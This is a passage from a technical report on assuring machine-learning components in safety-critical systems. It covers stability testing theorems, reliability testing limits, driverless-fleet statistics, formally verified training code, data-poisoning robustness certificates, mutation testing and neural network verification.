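Luo and Barber show that assuming the algorithm is moderately stable does not solve this problem. They measure stability by how much the loss on a new case changes, on average, when the developer removes one training example. The sabotaged algorithm does well on this measure because removing an image changes the loss only if that image was the trigger, so the average change is about one in a million.

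The assumption helps only if the algorithm is so stable that all its fitted models have nearly the same error rate. If $\beta_1$ is the average change in the loss, and the algorithm makes no random choices, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|R(\hat{f}_n) - R_n(A)\right| \le 2n\beta_1.$$

With 10,000 training examples, $\beta_1$ must be at most $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to guarantee that the model risk and the algorithm risk differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points on average. A held-out test of one model would then also be a good test of the algorithm. But if the developer can assume only that the average change is at most $2/n$, or 0.0002 here, the theorem's limit on power is the same as with no stability assumption.

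The same difficulty affects comparisons. Luo and Barber treat two algorithms as one algorithm that returns a pair of models, and then apply the argument above. If $\Delta$ is the average advantage of the better algorithm and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest advantage possible, then for large $N$ the power is at most about

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\Delta_{\max}}\right)^{N/n}.$$

With data for only one training set, the chance of detecting a real difference without assumptions is never more than $2\alpha$. If recipe B's miss rate is half a percentage point lower than recipe A's and $\Delta_{\max}$ is close to 1, the team would need data for at least 556 training sets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference without assumptions. The paired comparisons and corrected t-tests that teams normally use need far less data because they assume that the observed runs are a reasonable guide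 to the unobserved ones.

### Testing stability itself

Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, show that testing directly for stability runs into the same problem. They call an algorithm $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable if the probability that removing one training example changes the prediction for a new case by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. Their simplest test again divides the data into separate training sets. For each set, the assessor trains one model on all $n$ examples and another on $n - 1$ of them, with the same seed, and compares their predictions for one new case.

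To show with 95% confidence that large changes happen at most 5% of the time, the assessor needs 59 training sets without a large change. For a limit of 1%, the assessor needs 299. Kim and Barber prove that no black-box test can do better than this one in such cases if the number of possible examples is infinite. With data for only one training set and $\delta$ at 5%, the test has at most a 5.3% chance of confirming the stability of even a perfectly stable algorithm.

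The assessor gains almost nothing from being able to read the fitted models, or from knowing that they are all linear, because the assessor is uncertain about what the algorithm would do with other training sets, and even a simple model does not show that.

An assessor could not in practice try every digital image, although their number is finite, because there are $256^{10{,}000}$ possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend the result to finite data and limited computing time. Their bound on a test's power depends on the total number of examples that the assessor can feed into the algorithm across all its training runs. If that total is enough for only 20 runs at full size, a test with $\delta$ at 5% has a power of at most 14%, however much data the assessor has. They conclude that, with limited data, exhaustive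 search is essentially the only way to certify stability that works for every algorithm.

In objective LM-11, EASA nevertheless tells applicants to analyse the stability of their learning algorithm. Applicants can do this despite the theorems, because EASA does not require the analysis to be free of assumptions. But retraining a network ten times on resampled versions of one data set and getting similar results does not certify that the algorithm is stable. The applicant would also need to explain why other training sets should give similar results.

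Repeated runs are much more useful for exposing an unstable algorithm than for confirming a stable one, because one bad result can be enough. An assessor could reasonably use LM-11 to look for weaknesses, and treat finding none as encouraging but limited evidence.

### Four ways around the limit

The developer can analyse the algorithm mathematically instead of testing it as a black box. This is easy for $k$-nearest neighbours, which bases each prediction on the $k$ most similar training examples. Removing a random example from a training set of $n$ changes a prediction only if the example was one of those $k$, so the probability of a change is at most $k/n$. With 10 neighbours and 10,000 examples, that is 0.1%, and no tests are needed to establish it. The available proofs for deep networks are much weaker. Reading the code can still rule out an explicit trigger, even if it does not show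 how a strange image will affect training.

Another possibility is to change the algorithm so that it is stable by construction. *Bagging* trains many models on random parts of the data and averages their predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove that this stabilises any algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. If each model trains on a random half of the data, the average over all possible halves is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-stable whenever

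$$\delta\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)}.$$

With 10,000 training examples, removing one at random changes a predicted probability by more than five percentage points in at most about 1% of cases. This guarantee holds for any training set and any test case, including those outside the operational design domain. It holds because an example can influence only the models trained on it, and few examples can strongly influence the same prediction.

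Averaging over every possible half is impossible, so only a finite number of models can be used, which adds some random error. In this example, Soloff and colleagues' formula calls for about 4,800 models to guarantee stability at twice the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. It would be hard to run that many neural networks in a car, although small decision trees are easy to train in such numbers. The guarantee also covers removing a random example, not the most influential one. If each model predicts 1 for any image it has memorised and 0 otherwise, then with half-size bags, removing a memorised image from the training data lowers the average prediction for it from 0.5 to 0.

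Bagging would not show whether the algorithm is accurate, even with unlimited computing, because it can stabilise bad predictions as well as good ones. With half-size bags, the guaranteed stability is also too weak to justify treating one model's test result as the algorithm's.

The most common solution is to accept some assumptions, which a safety case can state explicitly. For example, a hypothetical developer trains five models on separate training sets and measures each one's error rate precisely. The average is 0.5%. From experience with similar systems, the developer assumes that error rates vary between training sets roughly normally, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points. The 95% upper limit on the algorithm risk is then $0.5 + 1.645 \times 0.2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.65\%$. With these assumptions, five training sets are enough to show that the risk is below 1%, compared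 with 299 without them.

The number of training runs needed depends mostly on the assumed spread of results between runs. If 1% of runs fail completely, there is about a 95% chance that none of five runs will show the problem. An assessor should therefore ask what the assumed spread is based on, and whether it comes from runs with the same architecture and similar data.

Such assumptions may often be reasonable. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) finds that cross-validation reduces the variance of benchmark scores surprisingly well. This is compatible with Luo and Barber's theorems, because a method can perform well on ordinary learning algorithms without a guarantee that covers every possible one.

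Finally, the developer can drop the claim about the algorithm and certify only the frozen model. This option usually needs the least data and is the easiest to defend. Each retrained model needs its own test, but in the example above, the developer could test a new model every month for 800 years before using as many labelled images as a single assumption-free test of the algorithm.

### Failures that are too rare to test for

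An error rate of 1% would be far too high for many safety-critical functions. In civil aviation, a failure that could cause a catastrophe should happen less than about once in $10^9$ flight hours. If failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the tester therefore needs

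$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

hours without a failure. For a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, this is about $3 \times 10^9$ hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need 342 years, and a single failure would mean starting again with a longer test.

A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same input, but it can still have a failure rate because its inputs vary randomly (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). Its probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong.

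Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine two shortcuts and reject both. Reliability growth models use the falling rate of failures during debugging to predict future reliability, but Butler and Finelli find that these models still need excessive testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, and to assume that the versions fail independently. Suppose that two versions each fail on one input in 10,000. If they fail independently, both will fail together on one input in 100 million. But if just 1% of the first version's failures are also failures of the second, both will fail on one input in a million, which is 100 times as often. Measuring such a small overlap would take an enormous amount of testing. Two neural networks trained on the same images could easily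 fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Suppose that the assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}.$$

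A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 10,000. An assessor who starts with strong evidence of reliability can be more confident, but the claim depends heavily on that earlier evidence. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims about software reliability.

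Modest claims can still be useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, so a developer who only follows the standards may miss a chance to reduce risk.

Pai's example shows where such a test might be practical. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs at airports to help warn pilots who are about to taxi into a restricted area. Because pilots are already supposed to watch for these signs, the safety assessment rates the loss of the warning as minor and allows it once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance among the parts of the system, accounts for an average of two signs per flight, and arrives at a failure limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for the machine-learning component.

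If that limit applies to each sign, the component would need to handle about 15,000 independent signs without a failure. Testing that many would be a lot of work but not impossible. The component uses a sequence of 12 images to decide whether a sign is present, so the test would involve about 180,000 images but only 15,000 trials.

Regulators set no such numerical limits for traditional aviation software. Instead, they ask for a more rigorous development process when a failure would be more serious. Pai expects them to require both numerical limits and a rigorous process for machine-learning components. A developer could meet both requirements for minor failures, but testing alone could not provide the evidence needed for catastrophic ones.

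### What driverless fleets can show

Cars drive far more than aircraft fly, but using operating records to show that driverless cars are safe would still take years of driving. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If driverless cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

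Companies have since built much larger fleets, and less serious crashes provide useful evidence sooner because they are more common. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its crashes with human benchmarks across 56.7 million driverless miles. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were few such crashes. Even a 39% reduction would be substantial, but the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the roads and conditions where the taxis drive.

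The evidence about deaths is much weaker. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's safety page listed 127 million driverless miles. At the rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have about 1.4 deaths over that distance on average. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a one-in-four chance of no deaths, so even a record of no deaths could not show that the taxis had a lower death rate than human drivers.

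These figures describe a whole service, including the cars' several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and route-planning software, and the company's decisions about where they drive. The service could have a good record despite a weak pedestrian detector if the other parts usually compensate for its errors. A good record also doesn't show that the detector's loss function or learning rate was a sensible choice, since a different one might have worked just as well.

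A good average can also hide a specific problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because some cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Such encounters are too rare to change the overall crash rate much.

An operating record is good evidence about future safety only if the system and its surroundings stay much the same. When a developer retrains the detector, the new model may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. The old record is still evidence about the sensors, the brakes and any code that has not changed. How much it applies to the new model depends on how similarly the two models behave, which the developer can investigate by running both on recorded journeys. Equal average scores are not enough to show that the models behave similarly. Recordings also cannot fully show what would happen if the new model made the car brake or turn at a different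 moment, since other road users might react differently.

A fleet's mileage usually comes from many software releases, so no single release may have driven the full distance. Together, the releases provide some evidence about the company's whole process for training, testing and approving new models, but the sample size for that evidence is the number of releases, not the number of miles. Suppose a company has made 20 releases without a serious new fault, and each release had the same independent chance of introducing one. The 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is still 14%. To get it below 1%, the company would need 299 releases without a serious new fault.

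## Proofs and checks on the training code

A network can pass its tests even if the training code contains a bug, so test results cannot show that the code implements the documented algorithm. A mathematical proof can show that the code does so, but not that the algorithm or its settings were a good choice. If a developer sets the learning rate a thousand times too high, a correct program will use that rate and probably return a useless model.

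A bug in the training code matters most if the developer plans to retrain or relies on a comparison between recipes. If the code for recipe A contains a gradient error and the code for recipe B does not, B may perform better only because of that error, even in a careful experiment over many seeds.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's guidance in *Verification of the learned model* applies formal verification to the finished model. Proofs about the training code are a separate line of work, and most cover only small or simple models.

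### Certigrad's proof about gradients

Training code repeatedly calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Mistakes in this calculation are hard to notice because noisy data or a poor choice of architecture can cause the same symptoms. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a case in Theano, a library then almost ten years old. The loss of a user's model kept growing, and the developers needed several experiments before they agreed that the library probably had a bug.

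Selsam and colleagues instead wrote their training software, Certigrad, in Lean. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program in which people write software, state theorems about it and build proofs that a computer can check. They illustrate the method with the function $\ln(1+e^x)$. Suppose that a programmer enters its derivative as $1/(1+e^x)$ and tries to prove that this is right. Lean reduces the claim to

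$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false unless $x = 0$. The programmer cannot complete the proof, and the right-hand side shows what the code should have been. A spot check at $x = 0$ would have missed the mistake, because both sides equal one half there.

Certigrad's main theorem covers networks that make random choices while calculating the loss. If $g$ is the network's structure, $\theta$ its weights and $X$ the values that it calculates in one random run, then

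$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{cost}(g, X)\right],$$

where bprop is the program's gradient and cost is the loss. Any single gradient may be too high or too low, but the average is exactly right. The theorem has preconditions, for example that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. Selsam and colleagues wrote a further program to prove that a particular network meets them. While proving a faster version of the code correct, they found and fixed two mistakes in it.

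Several things remain unproven. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers use rounded ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, so a correct update can have no effect. Certigrad also does its matrix calculations with Eigen, an external library that Selsam and colleagues did not verify. They took standard mathematical facts as axioms instead of proving them, which is risky because a single false axiom can make any statement provable. The main theorem is only about gradients, so it would still hold with a bad stopping rule or with test images mixed into the training data.

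To show that the software was practical, they trained a network that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits, with two layers for each task. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, a standard library, and each epoch took only 7% longer. Lean checks the proof once, during development, so the proof itself does not slow down training, and the main drawback was the time the developers had to spend.

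*TorchLean* (2026) extends this approach to a more familiar style of programming. Developers write models, optimisers and whole training loops in Lean, and the framework checks results from outside tools before accepting them. Proofs like these could support EASA's objective LM-03, which covers reliance on the training software, but not LM-02, which covers the reasons for the settings.

### Machine-checked generalisation bounds

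Certigrad's theorem also holds for a network that memorises its training set and fails on everything else. Other researchers have used proof assistants to check guarantees about performance on new data.

*Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCERT, a system built in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. A developer defines a learning procedure in Coq, proves a generalisation bound for it and extracts runnable code. Bagnall and Stewart also proved bounds for networks trained in TensorFlow on a large set of handwritten characters. The bound loosens as the number of possible models grows, so it is useful only for very small networks. A hypothetical network with 784 inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs has 7,940 weights, ignoring offsets. With 240,000 training images, the bound allows a gap between training and true error of about 30 percentage points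 at 8 bits per weight and 15 points at 2 bits. SMIRK's detector has almost a thousand times as many weights.

A much simpler model allows a stronger guarantee. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) uses Lean to study a classifier with a single threshold. In the paper's example, a patient has a disease exactly when the level of a blood protein is at or below an unknown threshold. The learning algorithm sets its threshold at the highest level among the sick patients in the training data, so it can misclassify only patients whose levels lie between that threshold and the true one.

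If at least one training patient falls in the range just below the true threshold that contains a share $\varepsilon$ of all patients, the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that none of $n$ training patients falls in this range is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so about 300 patients are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%.

This is a guarantee about the learning algorithm, and it needs only one training set of 300 examples. Luo and Barber's black-box test needed 299 training sets for a similar claim. The proof needs less data because it uses the algorithm's definition and assumes that a sharp threshold separates sick patients from healthy ones, which is rarely true of real blood tests.

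The argument above also contains a mistake that Tassarotti and colleagues found in textbooks, where many readers had missed it. A range containing exactly a share $\varepsilon$ of patients may not exist. For example, if half of all patients have a reading of 0, the other half have a reading of 1, and the true threshold is 0.5, any range ending at the threshold contains either half of the patients or none. The theorem is still true, and the textbooks prove it correctly elsewhere in other ways.

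*Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) explains how the same project wrote the learning algorithm as a Lean function, so that the proof applies to that definition and not to a description on paper. But the function uses exact real numbers, so a program on an ordinary computer only approximates it.

Recent projects have formalised more general theory. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) proved generalisation error bounds based on how well a class of models can match random signs. Their worked examples are linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs. The project took more than two years of mostly manual work. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) wrote about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours by planning the proofs themselves and having an AI agent fill in the details.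 They applied the results to linear regression, including a version that limits the total size of the weights. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) cites a Lean formalisation of the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which links learnability to a finite VC dimension.

These projects make mistakes in the theory less likely, but they do little to tighten its bounds for large networks, so a computer-checked bound can still be vacuous.

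*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) does cover a two-layer neural network. The Lean proof shows that the network's training error very probably shrinks towards zero if the hidden layer is wide enough. For 16 training examples, the required width is at least about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ neurons, which is over 300 million times the number of weights in SMIRK's detector. The theorem treats training as a continuous process instead of a series of steps, and it does not cover error on new data.

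Lean checks only that a theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions, so an assessor who sees the label "machine-checked" should read those assumptions. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes its results as machine-checked, but its generalisation theorem assumes the most important bound, as noted in its index. Zhu likewise reports that the version submitted for review assumed a limit on how far each neuron moves during training. The final version proves this limit, but Lean would accept either version.

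### Proofs that cover changes to the training data

EASA's objective LM-11 concerns how replaced examples or wrong labels affect training. A developer can test this by retraining with a few such changes, but for some simple learning algorithms a proof can cover every such change.

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, do this for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. They mainly consider an attacker who has added false examples to the training set. Their small example has 13 numbers, each labelled black or white. The best single question is whether a number is at most 10. Nine numbers are, and seven of these are white, so the tree classifies 5 as white with probability 7/9, or about 0.78.

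Suppose up to two of the 13 examples may be false. Checking every possibility would mean training 92 trees, one for each way of removing at most two examples. Drews and colleagues' tool, Antidote, works with counts of examples instead. The question "at most 10?" remains a best choice whichever two examples are removed. The probability of white is lowest, at 5/7 (0.71), if two white examples are removed, and highest, at 1, if two black ones are removed. The whole range is above one half, so the answer is white in every case.

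The saving is much larger on real data. For one image of a handwritten 7, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that removing up to 192 training examples would not change the classification. Brute force would have required training about $10^{432}$ trees. The method is *sound*, meaning that it never certifies a prediction that could change, but it is incomplete and sometimes fails to certify a prediction that could not change.

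Each proof covers one prediction, so a certificate for one image doesn't apply to another. It also covers only small changes to the existing training data, not an entirely new training set, in which nearly every example is different.

### How intervals widen during gradient training

For neural networks, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates an interval for every weight and updates it at each training step. The final intervals contain the weights of every network that the permitted versions of the training data could have produced.

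An invented model with one weight shows how this works. The model predicts the same number $w$ for every case, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$, where $y$ is the label. Training starts at $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, and each step uses all ten examples:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1\,(w - \bar{y}).$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average label. Five labels are 0 and five are 1, so $\bar{y} = 0.5$. If one label may be wrong, $\bar{y}$ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

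After one step, $w$ lies between 0.04 and 0.06. In the second step, the gradient $w - \bar{y}$ is at least $0.04 - 0.6 = -0.56$ and at most $0.06 - 0.4 = -0.34$. Subtracting a tenth of this from $w$ gives an interval from $0.04 + 0.034 = 0.074$ to $0.06 + 0.056 = 0.116$. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Steps | Range that $w$ can really have | Calculated interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 to 0.060 | 0.040 to 0.060 |
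| 2 | 0.076 to 0.114 | 0.074 to 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.26 to 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −11.1 to 12.1 |

The calculated interval always contains the true range, but after 50 steps it is too wide to be useful. The update uses $w$ twice, and interval arithmetic treats the two uses as if they could have different values. The lower end therefore combines the smallest $w$ with the gradient for the largest $w$. Each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.1 and adds 0.02, whereas the true range is never wider than 0.2.

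In this example, the developer can avoid the problem by rewriting the update as $0.9w + 0.1\bar{y}$, which uses $w$ only once. Deep networks can't be rewritten this simply because they use each weight in many connected calculations. Methods that need more computation can calculate the exact range for some linear models.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, turn these intervals into a generalisation bound. For a fixed seed, they calculate a set of weights that contains every result of replacing up to $k$ training examples. They then calculate a limit $U_k$ on how much the loss could change between neighbouring training sets in that range. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average gap between true and training loss is at most

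$$e^{\beta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{n\beta^2}{8}} \cdot \max_{0 \le k \le n} U_k e^{-\beta k},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The developer chooses $\beta$ in advance, and the default is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The factor $e^{-\beta k}$ gives less weight to training sets that differ more from the observed one. At 95% confidence, the correction in front is then about 3.9.

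This bound is evidence about the learning algorithm because it limits an average over training sets. It avoids Luo and Barber's limit on black-box tests because its calculation follows every operation in the training code. In their example of a sabotaged algorithm, the possible replacements would include the trigger image, so the calculated weights would include those of the useless model. The bound would therefore be large rather than misleadingly small.

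In their experiments, the bounds were far tighter than earlier bounds that were equally rigorous. They tested small networks on simple data, and final classification layers on top of pretrained image and language models. The bounds loosened as networks became deeper and training continued, for the reason shown in the one-weight example. Larger batches can help because each replaced example then has less influence on the average. Clipping gradients to a smaller maximum size also tightened the bounds.

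These results alone do not justify a larger batch or stricter clipping. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that a tighter bound may only mean that the intervals contain less slack, so a developer would still need to compare the resulting models on held-out data.

### Design rules for training programs

Most teams will not write their training code in Lean, but they can run checks that take less work on ordinary code. *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021) presents NeuraLint, a tool that looks for faults without running the training program. It represents the program as a graph of layers and settings, applies 23 rules to the graph, and reports the problems it finds.

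A typical design rule forbids starting all the weights at the same value. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they get the same gradient at every step and remain identical, so the network has fewer useful neurons than documented. A tool can catch this in seconds, before training starts.

NeuraLint found 64 faults and design problems in 34 real programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. Its recall was 70.5% and its precision 100%, so it missed about three in ten of the known problems and raised no false alarms. If the 64 reports were independent, the true share of false alarms among its reports could still be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence. The programs had known problems, and many came from people asking for help, so the results may not carry over to a safety team's reviewed code.

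A report with no violations is only weak evidence that the settings are right. Rules can catch choices that are almost always wrong, but they cannot show whether SMIRK's detector should have trained for ten epochs or twenty. A team may also have a good reason to break a rule, and it should record that reason in the development log.

### Planting faults to test the tests

*Mutation testing* checks whether a team's tests would detect a mistake. The tester deliberately introduces a fault, retrains the model, and sees whether the test results get worse. *DeepMutation* (2018) applied this idea to training data and training programs, using three models on handwritten digits and small photographs. It did not establish how closely the artificial faults resembled human mistakes.

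A later tool, DeepCrime, bases its faults on real ones. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime's developers proposed 35 kinds of fault and implemented 24. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the 24 come from 793 real faults, and the tool works with programs written in Keras, a popular library. DeepCrime can change the training data, loss, optimiser, initial weights and other settings.

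Because training is random, comparing one run with the fault to one without it would prove little. Suppose a team trains its detector ten times as documented and ten times with a learning rate that is too high. The average miss rates are 3.0% and 3.1%, and runs of each kind have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference of 0.1 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.13 points, so the tests have not detected the fault.

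DeepCrime scores a set of tests by the share of detectable faults that the tests catch, averaged over all the kinds of fault. A fault counts as detectable if it makes a clear difference on the training data, where the model should be most sensitive to changes. The score describes the team's tests, so DeepCrime has no detection rate of its own. *DeepMetis* adds test inputs designed to reveal faults, which raised the number of detected faults by 63% on average.

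False alarms are possible here too, so a team that tries all 24 kinds of fault needs Holm's correction or a similar one.

A fault may go undetected because the test set is too weak to reveal the damage or because the change does no harm. In the learning-rate example, the team could add harder images, such as pedestrians partly outside the camera's view, and compare the same twenty models again. If the models trained at the higher rate now miss many more pedestrians than the others, the original tests were inadequate. If the two groups still perform equally well, the team has some evidence that the exact learning rate matters little under those conditions.

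DeepCrime introduces only one fault at a time, but real faulty programs often contain several. A test set that detects a wrong loss function and a wrong activation function separately could still miss them together if one partly hides the effect of the other.

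## Proofs about the trained network

Correct training code can still produce a network that misses a pedestrian when the light changes slightly. Testing covers only a sample of such changes. *Network verification* instead tries to prove a statement about every input in a region at once. The statement has the form

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } X, \quad f(x) \text{ is in } S,$$

where $f$ is the trained network, $X$ is the region and $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs.

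The most common example is *local robustness*. The developer picks an image that the network classifies correctly, and lets $X$ contain every image whose pixel values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. The network is robust on $X$ if the correct class has the highest score for every image in $X$. With $\varepsilon = 1/255$, each pixel value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

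A verifier either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ that breaks the property), or stops without an answer, usually because it runs out of time.

### A network with two units

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A tiny network with two ReLU units computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

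for $x$ between −1 and 1. This is just the size of $x$ without its sign, so $y$ never exceeds 1. Suppose that the developer needs a proof that $y \le 1.5$.

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each unit and adds the ranges. Each unit's output lies in $[0, 1]$, so the sum lies in $[0, 2]$, which is too wide to prove the property. As in the one-weight training example, interval arithmetic allows the two uses of $x$ to have different values, although they must be the same.

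Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$. In the other half, the units' roles are reversed and $y$ has the same range. So $y$ stays below 1.5 across the whole region, which completes the proof.

The split helps because it fixes the sign of each unit's input. A unit is *stable* if its input has the same sign over the whole region, and *unstable* otherwise. A stable unit needs no split because it either passes on its input throughout the region or outputs zero throughout. Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so $k$ of them can produce $2^k$ cases, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 units. Some may be impossible, like the case above where both units are positive, but the verifier has to prove that.

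### Constraint solving

One way to search the cases is to translate the network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. For an unstable unit whose input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the output $v$ satisfies

$$v \ge 0, \quad v \ge z, \quad v \le u\,d, \quad v \le z - l(1-d), \quad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $d = 1$, these constraints force $v = z$, and if $d = 0$, they force $v = 0$. The developer then adds the opposite of the desired property, here $y > 1.5$, and asks the solver for an $x$ that satisfies all the constraints. If none exists, the property holds. For ReLU networks this method is complete in principle, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

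That time can be extremely long. Katz and colleagues (2017), who developed the Reluplex verifier, showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that this holds even for very simple networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or show that none exists, for every network.

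A ReLU network can encode logic puzzles. For the condition "A or not B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{ReLU}(B - A - C)$ outputs 1 only when the condition is false (B true, A and C false) and 0 in the other seven cases. One such unit per condition, plus two per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1, turns the puzzle into a network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

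NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest in which tools attempt the same problems on equally priced hardware. The 2025 contest included 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved all of them.

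### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Most leading tools avoid working through all the cases by using straight lines as bounds. For an unstable unit with input $z$ in $[l, u]$, the output always satisfies

$$a z \le \text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1. In the two-unit network, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to exactly 1, so they prove $y \le 1.5$ without any split. Linear bounds succeed here because they keep track of $x$, which interval arithmetic throws away.

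They are not always exact. For example, the output of another small network, $y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, rises from 0 to 0.5 on the same region and stays there. The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

| Method | Upper limit on $y$ |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 |
| Linear bounds, slope $a = 0$ for the subtracted unit | 1 |
| Linear bounds, best slope ($a = 0.5$) | 0.75 |
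| Split at $x = 0$, then linear bounds | 0.5 |

A better slope tightens the limit, but the proof still needs a split at $x = 0$. For $x$ below zero, both units output zero. For $x$ above zero, the first unit outputs exactly $x$, and a slope of 1 for the second gives a limit of $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The second unit is still unstable there, but its linear bound is tight enough that the proof needs two cases instead of four.

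*Branch and bound* repeats this process. The verifier quickly calculates bounds for the whole region, splits the region if the bounds are too loose, and stops working on any part for which the bounds prove the property. The competition's most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, tunes slopes like $a$ automatically and runs many of these calculations at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it can also use a constraint solver.

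A poor choice of split can waste a lot of time. Davis and colleagues (2026) tried lookahead, which evaluates possible splits before choosing one, in α,β-CROWN and another verifier, and found consistent speed-ups. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the region that need no further work. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, this more than halved the running time on one set of control problems.

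### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks of any architecture. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this *smoothed classifier*, not to the original network.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. If someone alters the image by a total distance $r$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), the two clouds of noisy copies still overlap. The probability of the winning answer therefore cannot fall below

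$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer stays the same as long as this is above one half, which means for every $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

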